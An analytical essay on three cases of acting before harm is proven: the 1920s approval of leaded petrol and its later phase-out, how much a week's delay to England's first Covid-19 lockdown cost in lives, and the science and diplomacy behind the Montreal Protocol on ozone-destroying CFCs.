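Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, spent years looking for an additive to stop engine knock. He described the search in a talk printed in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Adding 3% iodine or 2% aniline worked as well as adding 40% benzol, a liquid made from coal. Tetraethyl lead, an oily lead compound, had the same effect at only about one-thirteenth of 1%. Many people then feared that oil would soon run out, and Kettering expected engines designed for tetraethyl lead to get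 at least 50% more out of petrol.

He also acknowledged that alcohol and benzol allowed high compression without knocking. In October 1921 his chemist, Thomas Midgley, drove a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on a blend containing 30% alcohol, and praised the fuel to a meeting of engineers. Needleman and Gee report this in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* and add that alcohol from farm waste would have cost two dollars a gallon. Benzol was poisonous, and Midgley thought there was enough of it for only a fifth of the country's fuel. Even so, benzol blends made up 70% of the motor fuel sold in Baltimore in 1923, according to Standard Oil.

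Lead was therefore the cheapest and most compact solution, but not the only one. In *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, Kovarik (1994) argues that General Motors chose it over other workable additives. By April 1925 Kettering and Midgley were telling the press that nothing else would work.

### What people already knew about lead

A first-century Greek physician wrote that lead "makes the mind give way". In 1768 George Baker traced outbreaks of colic in Devon to lead in the cider presses. By 1914 doctors in Australia and the United States had reported children poisoned by chewing lead paint. Specialists also knew that lead builds up in the body, so small daily doses can eventually do harm.

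Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, head of the Public Health Service, raised this point with the chairman of General Motors. Midgley replied that the company had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental data, and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead. In March 1922 the company had asked Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, to investigate. Henderson wanted a free hand, and by his account the company then dropped the matter. General Motors instead paid the federal Bureau of Mines to experiment on animals, under an agreement that let the makers comment on and approve drafts before publication. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold the additive through a joint company as "Ethyl", a name that left out the word "lead".

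In late October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate. Five died within about a week, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more men had died at plants in Deepwater, New Jersey, and Dayton, Ohio. New York City banned leaded petrol for more than three years, and several states and other cities banned it for shorter periods. The makers suspended sales on 5 May 1925.

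These men had handled the concentrated compound, so their deaths did not show that the diluted fuel would harm anyone. According to *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, Henderson mistakenly believed in 1924 that the public would be exposed to tetraethyl lead at full strength. He made a better argument in a speech on 21 April 1925, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

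### The conference of May 1925

Cumming brought the makers, health officials, scientists and trade unionists together in Washington on 20 May 1925. He began by explaining that no federal law allowed him to restrict the product, even if it proved harmful. Only states and cities had that power.

The makers argued that they had corrected the faults in their factories, and that nobody had found a motorist or garage worker poisoned by the diluted fuel. They had some evidence for the second claim. Detroit's health department had interviewed 170 men who had handled leaded petrol or the concentrated fluid for an average of 11 months. Only nine had been ill at any time. Only one had blamed the petrol, and further questioning did not support his claim. Frank Howard, speaking for the makers, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that they could not justify abandoning it merely because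 of fears.

Henderson replied with a calculation. He used measurements he already had of carbon monoxide in New York's streets and garages to work out how much lead would accompany it if every car burned leaded petrol. In ten hours, a person on a busy street would inhale about half a milligram of lead, and a garage worker about two and a half milligrams. He relied on toxicologists' estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning in time. When an Ohio health official cited reports that had found no poisoning in his state, Henderson answered that not one good doctor in a thousand would recognise a mild case caused by inhaling the lead. Ordinary doctors had failed to recognise mercury poisoning even in hatters in Danbury, Connecticut, who shook so badly that they could not lift a glass of water.

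Alice Hamilton of Harvard, America's leading authority on industrial poisons, said she knew of no lead industry that anyone had made entirely safe, even under medical supervision. A conscientious employer could control a factory, she said, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" She urged the chemists to find something else, as she said British chemists had done during the war. In 1916 Britain was coating its fighter planes with a varnish that poisoned the workers. After 12 deaths its chemists found a substitute, although Britain badly needed the planes.

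By the afternoon the main dispute was over who bore the burden of proof. Joseph Aub, also of Harvard, calculated that adding lead to all American petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year over people who could not protect themselves. He was not certain this would poison anyone, but thought the makers should first have to prove it would not. Robert Kehoe, a physiologist in Cincinnati who worked for the makers, promised that they would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed an actual hazard, but said nobody should throw away so valuable a material "on the basis of opinions". The principle that harm must be shown before use is restricted is often called Kehoe's rule.

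Two of the health experts proposed that sales stay suspended until a committee had studied the question. Howard objected "most strenuously" to the conference making that decision, although he was inclined to agree that resuming sales would be a mistake. The final resolution asked for a committee and public money, and only praised the makers' own decision to suspend sales.

### Seven months and 252 men

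The committee had until January 1926. Its investigators went to Dayton and Cincinnati, where some drivers had used leaded petrol since 1923 and still had supplies. They examined 252 men, took blood samples, and measured the lead in their faeces. The doctors who examined the men did not know who had been exposed. Adding up the figures published by the Surgeon General's committee (1926) gives these results:

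| Group | Men | Share with more than 0.1 mg of lead per gram of ash |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 | 35% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 34% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, unleaded petrol | 21 | 47% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 71% |
| Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 | 98% |

The drivers showed no effect. The garage workers had absorbed some lead from the petrol, but had no symptoms that the doctors could attribute to it. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its sale and use.

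The study could not show that the public was safe. Its subjects were all adult men, although doctors already knew that lead poisoned children, and typical exposure was about two years. The comparison between drivers was also weaker than it looks. Both groups worked in Dayton, in the region where leaded petrol first came into general use, so the men whose own cars burned unleaded fuel may have been breathing lead from other cars. The committee found lead in these men but could not identify its source.

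Its members acknowledged most of this. They wrote that longer experience might show that storing even a little lead in the body led to poisoning or chronic disease in susceptible people, that wider use might create new hazards, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". They urged Cumming to ask Congress for money. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) records that a second conference adopted the report unanimously on 19 January 1926, and lists Hamilton among those present.

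Sales resumed that year. The Public Health Service recommended a maximum of three cubic centimetres of the additive per gallon, and the makers agreed. But the service never ran the long-term study. The Ethyl company paid for the next investigation, at the University of Cincinnati, which the health service helped plan. Needleman and Gee write that General Motors and Ethyl funded and conducted all the research on tetraethyl lead for the next 40 years. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, writes that leaded fuel made up 90% of American petrol from 1930 to 1976.

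### Kehoe's rule and Patterson's measurements

A reasonable argument for Kehoe's rule is that nobody can prove a substance is perfectly safe, and that in 1925 people also accepted lead in paint and batteries. But the rule protects the public only if independent researchers are looking for harm, and after 1926 hardly any were. Kehoe directed a laboratory that Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont had set up with $130,000. He had promised to respond to facts, but his employers funded nearly all the research that produced them.

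He also explained away the lead he found in people with no known exposure, concluding that some lead was natural and that the body could cope with it. Critics said his comparison groups had been contaminated, so he went to a remote farming village outside Mexico City and found lead in people there too. He took this as confirmation, but he had also found lead in the villagers' food and utensils, which could have been the source.

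Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, undermined this argument. He had worked out the age of the Earth from traces of lead in meteorites, which required keeping out the lead that contaminated ordinary laboratories. Using the same methods, he found much more lead near the surface of the ocean than in deep water, which suggested that most of it had arrived recently. In 1965 he argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones, and estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as they would without pollution. He and his colleagues then melted old snow from Greenland and found that the lead content of snowfall there had risen more than 200-fold since about 800 BC, most steeply after 1940.

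These measurements showed that Kehoe had been comparing heavily contaminated people with slightly less contaminated ones, so the lack of a difference between them was no reassurance. They did not show that the lead was hurting anyone. Direct evidence of harm at ordinary levels came in 1979, when Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in the teeth of children who had no signs of poisoning. Those with more lead did worse on intelligence tests and behaved worse in class, as *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* recounts.

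### The phase-out

The United States began removing lead from petrol partly to protect catalytic converters, which car makers were about to fit to clean up exhaust gases. Lead ruins the platinum inside them. In December 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency also issued the first limits based on health. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe drafting them. Ethyl and other companies sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the limits, ruling that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof that harm had already occurred, which was close to what Aub had asked for 51 years earlier.

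Average blood lead in Americans fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. That was hard to reconcile with the claim that petrol contributed little.

In 1985 the agency published a cost-benefit analysis of cutting lead in petrol by about 90%, to a tenth of a gram per gallon. Refiners would have to spend about $600 million in 1986 to make up for the missing lead. The agency valued the benefits that year at $7.8 billion, of which $5.9 billion came from lower blood pressure in adults, its least certain estimate. Lead also corroded engines and exhausts, and the expected savings on maintenance and fuel came to $1.1 billion, which was more than the refiners' cost even without counting any health benefits.

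Japan acted before the United States, and Britain acted after both, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. China banned leaded petrol in July 2000. In Shanghai, which had started three years earlier, the share of children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from 57.8% in 1997 to 5.8% in 2006 (*Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*). Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

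### Estimates of the harm

*Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* reports a 2022 estimate by Michael McFarland and colleagues that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points. The average loss was between two and three points per person, and nearly six for people born in the late 1960s. More than 170 million of the Americans alive in 2015 had over 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as children, a level that worried doctors only decades later. In the 1970s the official threshold for concern was as high as 60 micrograms.

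McFarland's group estimated Americans' blood lead from national surveys and records of leaded petrol use, then converted it into IQ points using earlier studies of children. The total is less precise than it sounds, partly because national surveys of blood lead began only in 1976, so the group had to infer the exposure of anyone who was a child before then. Children also took in lead from paint and pipes, and those with the most lead were often poor, and poverty also affects test scores. The total also depends heavily on the conversion, because the first few micrograms seem to do the most damage. One study cited in *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* estimated a loss of 7.4 IQ points as blood lead rose from 0 to 10 micrograms, but only 2.5 more between 10 and 30.

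The worldwide figures are even rougher. The United Nations Environment Programme says that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year and saves about $2.4 trillion. These numbers come from a 2011 study that extrapolated from a few well-studied countries, so they indicate little more than the scale of the harm.

### Judging the decision by what was known in the 1920s

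None of the evidence on IQ can be held against the people who decided in 1925 and 1926. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence of such effects at low exposure to 1979. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard's medical school, summed up what the conference did establish. He said there was clearly a hazard, nobody knew how large, and only long and careful study could show whether it was safe to continue.

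That was enough to justify keeping the suspension, which was already working as a temporary measure. This would have caused little disruption, because car makers had not yet designed engines around the fuel and, as Kettering himself said, could not do so until it was on sale everywhere. Research could have continued, since investigators could have supplied a few garages without reopening sales nationwide. A permanent ban would have been harder to defend in 1926, because nobody had found a poisoned driver and the obvious substitutes were expensive, scarce or toxic.

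Edsall then joined the committee and signed its report after seven months. The report's wording was defensible, because there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol and the committee said clearly what it did not know. The worse mistake was to let sales resume without securing the further research. Congress and the Public Health Service could have corrected this in any later year but did not for about four decades, while engines, refineries and fuel standards adapted to lead. Once Patterson published in 1965, the main reason for thinking ordinary exposure safe was gone, and even someone who had sided with the makers in 1925 had good reason to support restrictions.

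What Americans would have burned instead is less certain. Needleman and Gee cite evidence that about two dozen industrial countries were already using other anti-knock fuels in 1925, mostly alcohol blends, and that US Navy tests in 1933 found petrol with 20% alcohol almost exactly as good as leaded petrol. The government never published those tests. Drivers would probably have paid somewhat more for fuel, at least until refiners learned to make better petrol without lead, as they eventually did.

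## Covid-19 in Britain: the price of one week in March 2020

Restricting cigarettes or leaded petrol a week late made very little difference. In an epidemic, infections can grow several-fold in a week, so researchers can try to estimate how many people died because of even a short delay. Two groups have done this for England's first Covid-19 lockdown, which began on 23 March 2020.

Their question became a political one on 20 November 2025, when the independent UK Covid-19 Inquiry published *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, its report on how the country's leaders had responded. It judged four governments, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own public health policy. The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, summarised their response in the report as "too little, too late".

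### From the first reports to the lockdown

Around 8 January 2020, a report from the Chinese city of Wuhan alarmed Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, according to *16 October 2023* (2023), a UK Covid-19 Inquiry hearing transcript. The virus had reached England by the end of the month. The BBC's *Lockdown could have been avoided* reports the Inquiry's finding that the threat "should have been clear" by then.

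On 11 February a group at Imperial College London published an estimate that about 1% of infected people would die. The government's worst-case planning assumed that up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. In a country of 67 million, the two figures implied more than 500,000 deaths. But the government's scientific advisers wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups, and their modelling committee did not report a fatality rate until after 1 March. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial group, criticised this caution in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

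Hallett calls February "a lost month". Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired no meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, and government activity slowed during the school holiday, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). The health department gave misleading assurances that the country was well prepared.

Britain tested too few people to know how far the virus had spread. By 12 March containment, which meant tracing and isolating every case, had failed. The BBC reported that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon it. Until the weekend of 14 and 15 March, Whitty and the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, advised ministers to delay restrictions until infections were closer to their peak, partly because they thought the public might tire of them. According to The Week's *Five things we learned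 from the Covid Inquiry report*, the Inquiry found that the scientists had not appreciated how likely hospitals were to be overwhelmed before that peak. England had only about 4,000 adult intensive care beds. Italy, where hospitals in the north were overflowing, had already locked down on 9 March.

From 12 March the government asked people with a fever or a persistent cough to stay at home. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than previously estimated. On 16 March Johnson asked everyone to avoid unnecessary contact and whole households to isolate if one member had symptoms. Pubs and schools closed on 20 March, and on 23 March he ordered people to stay at home.

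### How much a week matters when cases double

On 16 March Johnson told the public that cases could double every five or six days. Ferguson later estimated the mid-March doubling time at 3.7 to 4.2 days. If infections double every *d* days, they multiply by 2 to the power of 7/*d* in a week, so a small error in *d* makes a large difference to the number of infections a week later.

| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in two weeks |
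|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 2.2 times | 5 times |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 7 times |
| 4.2 days | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 3.7 days | 3.7 times | 14 times |
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 25 times |

When infections double every three and a half days, 100,000 infected people become 400,000 in a week. If a lockdown works equally well whenever it begins, starting it a week later leads to four times as many infections on each day that follows, and about four times as many deaths.

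Reversing this growth takes longer than the growth itself did. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* that midway through the first lockdown each infected person passed the virus to 0.68 others on average. Epidemiologists call this number R, and an epidemic shrinks when it is below 1. If about six and a half days separate one infection from the next, an R of 0.68 halves infections roughly every 12 days. Two doublings that took a week would therefore take more than three weeks of lockdown to undo.

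### Where the 23,000 comes from

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that a lockdown "on or immediately after 16 March" would have meant about 23,000 (48%) fewer deaths in England by 1 July (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*). It also found that if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

The 23,000 figure comes from Knock and colleagues, a group at Imperial that included Ferguson. Their model divides people by age and by whether they can still catch the virus, have caught it but cannot yet pass it on, are infectious, or have recovered. It handles care homes and hospitals separately. They fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys in each of England's seven health service regions, and let the trend in transmission change only on the dates of important policy changes.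 Then they changed the start date of the lockdown and ran the model again.

| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March, as happened | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The number of deaths prevented could therefore be from about 10,000 to 33,000. In the model, extending the lockdown by two weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December, which is fewer than even the lower figure.

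In this model, a week's delay roughly doubled the deaths, although the doubling arithmetic suggests it should have more than tripled them. This is probably because people had already begun to keep apart by 16 March, so infections were growing more slowly during the week of delay. A separate study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, supports this explanation. It moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier, and estimated 74% fewer cases by 1 June, about 34,000 fewer deaths, and a full lockdown of 35 days instead of 69.

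In February 2026 Ed Humpherson, the head of the statistics regulator, told the Inquiry in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that its summary risked misleading readers about what the 23,000 figure refers to. He acknowledged that Knock and colleagues had not explicitly set out the alternative history behind the figure. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the regulator was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions on the timing of lockdowns. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reported that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing critics of lockdown policy, went further and accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact.

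They are right about the wording. Knock and colleagues wrote that an earlier lockdown "could have reduced" deaths and gave a wide range, but the Inquiry wrote in its summary that there "would have been" 23,000 fewer deaths, without giving a range.

### Were infections already falling?

A more fundamental objection is that the lockdown may not have reversed the epidemic's growth. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood (2020), a statistician at Edinburgh, worked backwards from deaths, which doctors record much more reliably than cases. People who died of Covid had caught it about three and a half weeks earlier on average, though this varied widely. Wood calculated the daily numbers of fatal infections that would best reproduce the record of deaths. He found that these infections were declining before the first full day of lockdown on 24 March.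 In Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, they began to decline only a day or two later.

An influential earlier study by Flaxman and colleagues had credited the lockdown with the decline, but its model allowed R to change only when the government announced a new measure. When Wood let R change gradually in the same model, the decline again began before the lockdown.

Wood's analysis is good evidence that voluntary changes and the advice of 16 March did much to reduce transmission, but weaker evidence that they would have been enough. Most of the people who died were old, and they may have started avoiding other people sooner than the young did. How far R had fallen below 1 also matters, because hospitals were already filling up. At an R of 0.9, infections shrink by a tenth with each round of transmission, compared with almost a third at the 0.68 estimated for the lockdown.

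If Wood is right, the estimate of 23,000 is too high, because it depends on what a compulsory lockdown added. His analysis is an argument against the lockdown but not against acting sooner, and it makes the Inquiry's claim about lighter measures more plausible. If advice and caution could start infections falling by about 20 March, the same advice a week earlier would probably have prevented most of the first-wave deaths, perhaps without any lockdown.

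An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis that found lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3% on average. This is some reason to doubt that compulsion had a large benefit. But the average covers places that locked down at very different stages of their epidemics, so it can't show how much difference one week made while infections were tripling.

The Inquiry rejects the criticism that the lockdown of 23 March was wrong, because all four governments had "clear and compelling advice" to impose it and the loss of life without it would have been unacceptable. The Inquiry is judging the decision by what ministers could know at the time, so it can be correct even if Wood is also right. He reconstructed March's infections using data on April's deaths, which nobody had on 23 March.

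### Deaths postponed, and the costs of lockdown

Some of the people an earlier lockdown would have saved might have died in a later wave. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry does not claim the pandemic's total of 227,000 British deaths would have been lower. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the autumn restrictions had also come earlier. They estimated that R was 0.88 in England's second lockdown, but would have been 1.05 if nobody had gained immunity in the first wave. With fewer people immune, the same restrictions might not have stopped the epidemic from growing.

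Still, delaying an infection made it less dangerous. The group estimated that the share of infected people who died fell from 1.00% to 0.79% during the first wave, as treatment improved and hospitals became less crowded. Vaccination began that December. Some of the 23,000 would have died later anyway, but nobody has shown how many.

Wood also objected to the cost. He estimated that the British population might have lost about 3 million years of life in an epidemic with minimal restrictions. The gap in life expectancy between richer and poorer Britons had widened by the equivalent of 9 million years since the financial crisis of 2008, and the economic shock of 2020 was much larger. Official forecasts put the extra government borrowing at up to £660 billion. Even if the restrictions had saved all 3 million years, £660 billion would come to £220,000 per year of life saved. Britain usually pays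 no more than £30,000 per year of life for a drug.

These comparisons overstate the harm done by lockdown itself. Austerity and other causes may account for part of the gap that grew after 2008, and a large uncontrolled epidemic would also have damaged the economy. Sweden's economy shrank by 2.9% in 2020 without a lockdown, while the UK's shrank by 9.9%. Hallett agrees that the lockdowns left "lasting scars", interrupted childhood and delayed the diagnosis of other illnesses. She says the Inquiry does not advocate lockdowns, and that governments have to act early to avoid them. The severe damage done by lockdown is a reason to prefer early, lighter measures, and a lockdown half as long would also have done less damage.

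### What was justified before 23 March

During the hearings, the Cabinet Office maintained that it had got some big decisions right very early, while several senior scientists said there was evidence at the time for locking down a week sooner (openDemocracy's *Government maintains it ‘got big decisions right’ as Covid inquiry breaks*). Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser in 2020, blames the experts, who he says "advised us to do almost nothing".

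The record partly supports Cummings. To order a lockdown before 14 March, the prime minister would have had to overrule his two most senior scientific advisers. By 16 March they had changed their minds, the government knew it had badly undercounted cases, and Imperial had published a forecast that slowing the epidemic without stopping it would still lead to about 250,000 deaths. A lockdown was therefore defensible from that day. Ministers could also reasonably have waited a few days to see whether the new advice was working, but they had already let infections grow so far that they had no time to find out.

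The government's delay in February is harder to excuse. More testing, plans for restrictions and a working contact-tracing system would have cost little if the virus had faded away. These were holding measures, unlike the mass vaccination that the United States began in 1976 against an influenza epidemic that never came. With more testing and tracing, ministers would also have known in early March how far the virus had spread, which was the main thing they did not know.

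### Autumn 2020: England and Scotland

By the autumn most of these excuses no longer applied. Scientists had predicted a second wave, testing was much better, and ministers had seen the harm a few days' delay could do. Knock and colleagues estimate that R had risen above 1 in every English region by mid-August. On 21 September the government's scientific advisers proposed a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections down. Johnson relied on weaker measures instead. By the same estimates, these failed to get R below 1 in most regions.

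| | England | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Lifted most restrictions on 4 July, despite advice that this was high-risk | Eased more gradually |
| September | Limited gatherings to six people | Banned most visits to other people's homes |
| October | Introduced three tiers of local restrictions | Closed pubs across the central belt, where most Scots live |
| November | National lockdown from 5 November | Strictest local rules in Glasgow and ten other areas from 20 November |

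The Inquiry found that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened England's second lockdown or possibly avoided it. *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*, by Garden Court North Chambers, whose barristers represented bereaved families, quotes the Inquiry's criticism of "Mr Johnson's oscillation" over tougher rules. Hallett found that quick, strict local measures in Scotland made cases grow much more gradually, so the country needed no national lockdown that autumn.

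The comparison supports acting early, but it is an imperfect test. Scotland began the autumn after a more cautious summer, and its strictest rules closed shops and pubs for more than two million people, so many Scots were close to being locked down. Wood also found that English infections were falling before the November lockdown, as he had found for the March one. If he is right, the local restrictions worked better than Knock and colleagues estimated.

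Wales tried a two-week circuit-breaker lockdown from 23 October, although its government had received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions. Hallett concluded that the lockdown came too late to reduce R significantly. But Knock and colleagues cite a study in which it reduced transmission more than England's November lockdown did, perhaps because it coincided with a school holiday. Any benefit was temporary, and Wales was in lockdown again before Christmas.

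Scotland's advantage did not last either. The Alpha variant, which emerged in Kent that autumn, spread at least 43% more easily than earlier strains. Against Alpha, restrictions that had held R at 0.88 would have let it rise to about 1.3. All four governments still kept planning to relax restrictions for Christmas until infections were critical, and England and Scotland began new lockdowns in the first week of January 2021. They acted sooner against the Delta variant that spring, delaying planned relaxations while more people got vaccinated.

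## The ozone layer: action before the proof was complete

A lockdown begins to reduce infections within days, but the ozone layer takes decades to respond to a ban on the chemicals that destroy it. Governments agreed to limit those chemicals in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and scientists expect the damage over Antarctica to last until about 2066. If governments had waited for unmistakable harm, people would have had to live with it for most of a lifetime. The protocol is the best-known case of governments acting before the harm was unmistakable, although they hesitated for years before signing it.

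Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise damage crops and cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

### How a safe refrigerant destroys ozone

Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and a leak could kill a family. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, found a replacement in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. He showed that they were harmless to breathe and did not burn by inhaling some in front of an audience and blowing out a candle with it. General Motors and the chemical company DuPont sold them as Freon. By the 1970s manufacturers used CFCs in aerosol sprays, foams, air conditioners and refrigerators (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026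 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

In 1971 and 1972 the British scientist James Lovelock measured one of these gases in the air from Britain to Antarctica. The amount suggested that nearly all of the gas the industry had ever released was still in the air. He wrote that the gas posed "no conceivable hazard".

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gas would eventually go. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with anything near the ground, so they drift upwards for years until they reach the stratosphere. In a paper in *Nature* in June 1974, Molina and Rowland argued that ultraviolet light there splits off a chlorine atom, which then attacks ozone in two steps:

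- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can repeat the cycle. It may destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound. Because CFCs survive in the air for fifty to a hundred years or more, ozone loss would continue long after production stopped.

The prediction came from laboratory chemistry. In 1974 nobody had observed any ozone loss, or even found the chlorine compounds in the stratosphere that the theory required.

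### The aerosol ban of 1978

Aerosol sprays accounted for more than half of American CFC use, and they were easy to give up. Many shoppers switched to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays before any law required it, and in 1975 the wax manufacturer S. C. Johnson announced it would stop using CFCs. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences broadly confirmed the theory. It estimated an eventual ozone loss of about 7%, with a range of 2 to 20%, but advised the government to wait up to two years before regulating.

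Federal agencies began drafting rules almost at once. In March 1978 they banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols, and most of the ban took effect by the end of that year. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community, whose producers exported a lot, agreed only to cut aerosol use by 30% and to add no new production capacity.

The ban was cheap because hydrocarbon propellants such as butane cost less than CFCs. That limited its value as a precedent, because CFCs had no such ready substitute in refrigerators, insulating foam or the cleaning of electronic circuits.

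### The stall

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to freeze the remaining uses. Producers and users formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and the Reagan administration let the proposal drop. The forecasts had also become less alarming. The National Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose to 16.5% in 1979, then fell to between 5 and 9% in 1982 and between 2 and 4% in 1984. Meanwhile the other uses grew enough to offset most of the reduction from the aerosol ban.

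International talks also stalled. The United States and its allies wanted everyone to ban aerosols, while the Europeans wanted a cap on everyone's production capacity, so each side proposed what it had already done. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore contained no limits. According to the UN's weather agency, WMO, it provided a framework for cooperation in research, observation and scientific assessment.

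In 1984 the danger looked smaller than it had five years earlier, but the estimate had risen and fallen so much that regulators had little reason to be confident in it. An error would take most of a century to undo.

### The hole nobody had predicted

Two months after the Vienna meeting, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported measurements from their station at Halley Bay. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units equal a layer of ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. The October average over Halley had fallen from about 300 units in the 1960s to below 200 by 1984.

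NASA's satellite had recorded the same decline, but its software flagged such low readings as probable errors, and the team was still checking them when the British paper appeared. Molina and Rowland's theory implied a gradual loss high in the stratosphere. It did not predict the hole, a collapse lower down that occurred over Antarctica every spring.

Scientists had three competing explanations for the ozone loss over Antarctica. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed in 1986 that clouds of ice and acid, which form only in extreme cold, turned harmless chlorine compounds into reactive ones. Some scientists thought winds were lifting air with little ozone from below, and others thought the recent peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone.

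Solomon was right. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, explains that each winter a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps cold air over Antarctica. Clouds form in that air, and when sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine begins to destroy ozone. The decisive evidence came from a research aircraft that flew into the hole from southern Chile in August and September 1987. Its instruments showed ozone dropping wherever chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, rose. One of the clearest records came from a flight on 16 September, the day governments signed the treaty in Montreal.

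Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates deliberately did not consider the hole because nobody yet knew its cause. The hole probably still influenced them by making the subject urgent at home, but formally they acted on the 1974 theory and on measurements showing that chlorine in the atmosphere was increasing.

### A treaty built to be changed

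The 24 countries and the European Community that signed in Montreal agreed to freeze consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level and to halve it by the end of the 1990s. They also agreed to freeze consumption of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. This was a compromise. American government scientists had calculated that it would take a cut of about 85% just to stop CFCs from accumulating.

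The treaty made up for its weak targets with a procedure for tightening them. It required expert panels to review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. After a review, a two-thirds majority of members could tighten the limits on any listed chemical, provided that majority represented enough of the world's consumption. The new limits bound every member without further ratification, and only adding new chemicals required a formal amendment. Members agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

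Harry Slaper and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 1996 how much this mattered for skin cancer:

| Policy | Projected change in skin cancer due to ozone loss |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | Up to four times as many cases by 2100 |
| The 1987 limits, never tightened | Up to twice as many cases by 2100 |
| The limits agreed in Copenhagen in 1992 | Almost 10% more cases at the peak, around 2060 |

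On these figures the treaty that governments signed in 1987 would have failed if they had left it alone.

### Why the industry gave way

Cigarette and petrol companies resisted restrictions for decades. CFC makers were also rich and well organised, and by the 1980s a modern household or hospital could hardly do without their products. But their customers only wanted cold food and clean circuit boards, and most would not notice a different gas in the pipes. Customers could also keep an existing refrigerator until it wore out.

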